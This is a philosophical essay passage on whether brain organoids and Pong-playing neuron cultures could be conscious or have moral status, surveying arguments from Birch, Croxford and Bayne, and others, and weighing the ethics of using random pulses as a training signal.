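Cultured neurons can't report feelings, so researchers have to reason from the brains of people who can. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024), the philosophers James Croxford and Tim Bayne argue that organoids without input or output are not plausible candidates for consciousness. Because there are at least 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, they look for requirements that most theories share instead of relying on one.

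They think one such requirement is a history of having a body and interacting with the world. Every brain known to support consciousness has had this history, and it shapes how the brain develops. A child born with cataracts in both eyes never gains normal sight if surgeons remove them only after the age of ten, whereas an adult who develops cataracts and has them removed decades later sees normally straight away. A dreaming brain receives very little from outside, but it is not a counterexample because it has had years of practice with a body.

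Croxford and Bayne's other requirement is representation. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless somebody reads it as one. Similarly, they argue, a pattern of activity represents something only if the rest of the system uses it as a representation. They doubt that an isolated organoid uses its activity this way.

However, they exclude organoids connected to computers, and say there may be a strong case for caution about those. Their conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to the Pong cultures or the organoids that balanced a pole. Their reasons still carry some weight, because the Pong cultures grew with almost no outside input before they played, and eight electrodes are a very poor substitute for a body. But the argument about representation would weaken if a culture passed the devaluation test, because the culture would be using some internal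 state to represent a burst of pulses that hadn't arrived yet.

A comparison with other brain tissue also favours the sceptics. Researchers have long studied pieces of brain removed from people and animals. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating neural organoids and AI* that scientists generally regard these pieces as non-conscious, even though they can be much larger than organoids, have a mature structure and may even have stored memories. This is a good reason not to treat organoids as special, but it is weaker evidence that organoids feel nothing, because nobody can check whether the pieces of brain feel anything either. Harris and colleagues consider consciousness in current organoids highly improbable, but they think the common argument that organoids can't be conscious because they lack bodies and senses is too simple.

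In an interview with Undark (2025), Matthew Owen discusses the idea that the whole human being is conscious, rather than the brain. On this view, an organoid could never be conscious because it is only a part, and no evidence from the dish could show otherwise.

### Precaution and the brainstem

Birch rejects that last idea as a basis for policy, because a brain without the rest of its body might still feel. He doesn't ask whether a system is probably sentient. He asks whether it is a "sentience candidate", which requires two things:

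- The evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore.
- The evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions.

Birch thinks the reasonable theories of sentience range widely, from those in which it requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to those in which mechanisms in the midbrain, or something equivalent in an insect, are enough.

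The number of neurons is a poor guide to whether something can feel. Bees have about a million, roughly as many cells as a Pong culture started with, and Birch counts bees as candidates for sentience. The human cerebellum has 69 billion, more than the rest of the brain combined, but there is strong evidence that it doesn't generate conscious experience. People born without one have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally.

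The cerebellum appears to predict the sensory results of movements and to register when those predictions are wrong. If it does this without producing experience, then a system can register an error without feeling it. Even if a culture of neurons does work to reduce prediction errors, as active inference implies, that alone is little reason to think it feels them.

Birch looks for a brainstem. The reasonable theories differ on why it matters, but all imply that a human whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing. This is why doctors may take organs from a brain-dead donor. Current organoids have no working brainstem, so Birch doesn't regard them as candidates for sentience. The same reasoning applies to a flat layer of cortical cells.

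Birch proposes that an organoid of any size becomes a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial equivalent would also count, which could matter for cultures on chips because software might fill the brainstem's role. A timer that turned the pulses off at night presumably wouldn't qualify, but a program that monitored a culture's overall activity and moved it between rest and alertness would be harder to rule out.

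Birch is also uneasy about how organoids develop. One team grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded their electrical activity. A statistical model trained to estimate the age of premature babies from their brain waves could also estimate the age of the older organoids better than chance. Birch calls this a wake-up call, but stresses that it doesn't make an organoid equivalent to a baby's brain. Croxford and Bayne reply that such activity may be a general precondition for brain development rather than a sign of consciousness. Flat cultures also produce synchronised bursts, so bursting alone is even weaker evidence of consciousness.

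Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, think that sceptics have become too confident. They point out that heart organoids begin to beat once they are mature enough, and ask what principle would allow brain organoids to acquire other brain functions but never consciousness. The question is fair, but the comparison with hearts is a bit misleading. A single heart muscle cell can beat by itself in a dish, so it's no surprise that a ball of them can, whereas hardly anyone thinks that a single neuron is slightly conscious.

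Wood and colleagues' argument also applies only to organoids that contain several brain regions. They mention organoids playing Pong, but the cells that played Pong in Kagan's experiment formed a flat cortical layer. Even if the argument is right, it gives no particular reason to worry about those cells.

### What an unfelt goal would be worth

If a culture pursues regular pulses but feels nothing, whether anyone owes it those pulses depends on what gives a thing moral status. A thing has moral status if it matters for its own sake, not just because somebody else cares about it.

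Ishida and colleagues report wide agreement that sentience is enough for some moral status. If sentience is also necessary, a goal the culture does not feel has no moral value in itself, and frustrating that goal does not harm the culture. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* sets its moral limit at consciousness, because an organoid could not suffer before becoming conscious.

A rival view is that it can be bad for someone not to get what they want, whatever they feel. Suppose a woman wants her husband to be faithful, but he cheats and she never finds out. Many people think something bad has happened to her, although she feels no worse. Or imagine a conscious person who makes plans but has never felt pleasure or pain. It would still seem wrong to destroy her life's work for fun.

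But both of these people know what they want. A system without that knowledge or any experience is closer to the bacterium. If a culture's "pure desire" for regular pulses, in Dretske's thin sense, were enough to give it moral status, every missed ball in Pong would be a small wrong. That's very hard to believe, and a defender of the desire view can avoid this conclusion by counting only desires that represent their object or that the system can weigh against one another. The Pong results don't show that cultures have either kind.

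Views that base moral status on agency lead to a similar conclusion. Ishida and colleagues say that a hybrid of human neurons and machines already appears to show goal-directed activity. They add that the moral importance of such activity is controversial, and that any moral status it gave would be lower than a sentient being's.

Tests for goals could also miss suffering, which matters most. Birch points out that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost, because the brain's pain mechanisms can become active without any signal from the body. An organoid might one day develop versions of those mechanisms and suffer without pursuing any goal. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and attribute pain to tissue that feels none. They have begun to model pain pathways by joining pieces of neural tissue, and Ishida and colleagues warn against confusing a response to a harmful stimulus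 with the feeling of pain.

### Random pulses as a training signal

The moral question about the Pong experiment mostly concerns the strong random pulses that followed each miss. A culture missed about 69 times a session and so received nearly 1,400 of these pulses, which took up four to five minutes of every twenty.

*Playing Brains* warns that a design like this may risk creating artificial suffering. If the free energy principle, which is the Pong team's own framework, is correct, and if feeling is connected to free energy as the neuropsychologist Mark Solms proposes, then training a system by making its input unpredictable might mean training it with something unpleasant. The paper accepts that the Pong cultures may not have been conscious and presents later versions as the greater worry. But Birch places Solms among the theorists who locate sentience in the midbrain. On that theory,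 a layer of cortical cells lacks the part of the brain needed for sentience, whatever its free energy.

Even if cultures felt something, it wouldn't be obvious which part of the experiment was bad for them. The random pulses are the natural candidate, because the cultures seemed to learn from them. But Shahaf and Marom's cultures learned to end regular pulses, so by the same reasoning those might be unpleasant too. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* suggests that an organoid could suffer from sensory deprivation. In that case, the long silence between games might be worse than anything in the game, and the random pulses might even be a relief. The second part of Birch's definition is meant to address this problem. Nobody can design a sensible precaution for a culture without some idea of what is good or bad for it.

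If only sentience counts morally, the random pulses probably wrong nobody at present. The same is true if desires count, unless very thin desires qualify, in which case the harm lies in withholding the regular pulses. Replacing the random pulses with silence would protect a culture that might suffer from them, but it wouldn't help a culture with an unfelt desire for regular pulses, because the culture still wouldn't receive them.

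Ishida and colleagues argue that stopping organoid research because of a remote chance of sentience could push researchers back to animals, which are likely to suffer far more. They prefer to test whether the research is proportionate, meaning that its aim is important, its method serves that aim, no better option exists and the method goes no further than it needs to. If a type of tissue does become a sentience candidate, Birch suggests either a ban on that type or a licensing system like the one for animal experiments.

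The random pulses are hard to justify under the last two parts of the proportionality test because nobody knows whether they are needed. Training some cultures with only the regular pulses would show whether the random ones contribute anything. If they don't, experimenters could stop using them without settling what a culture feels.
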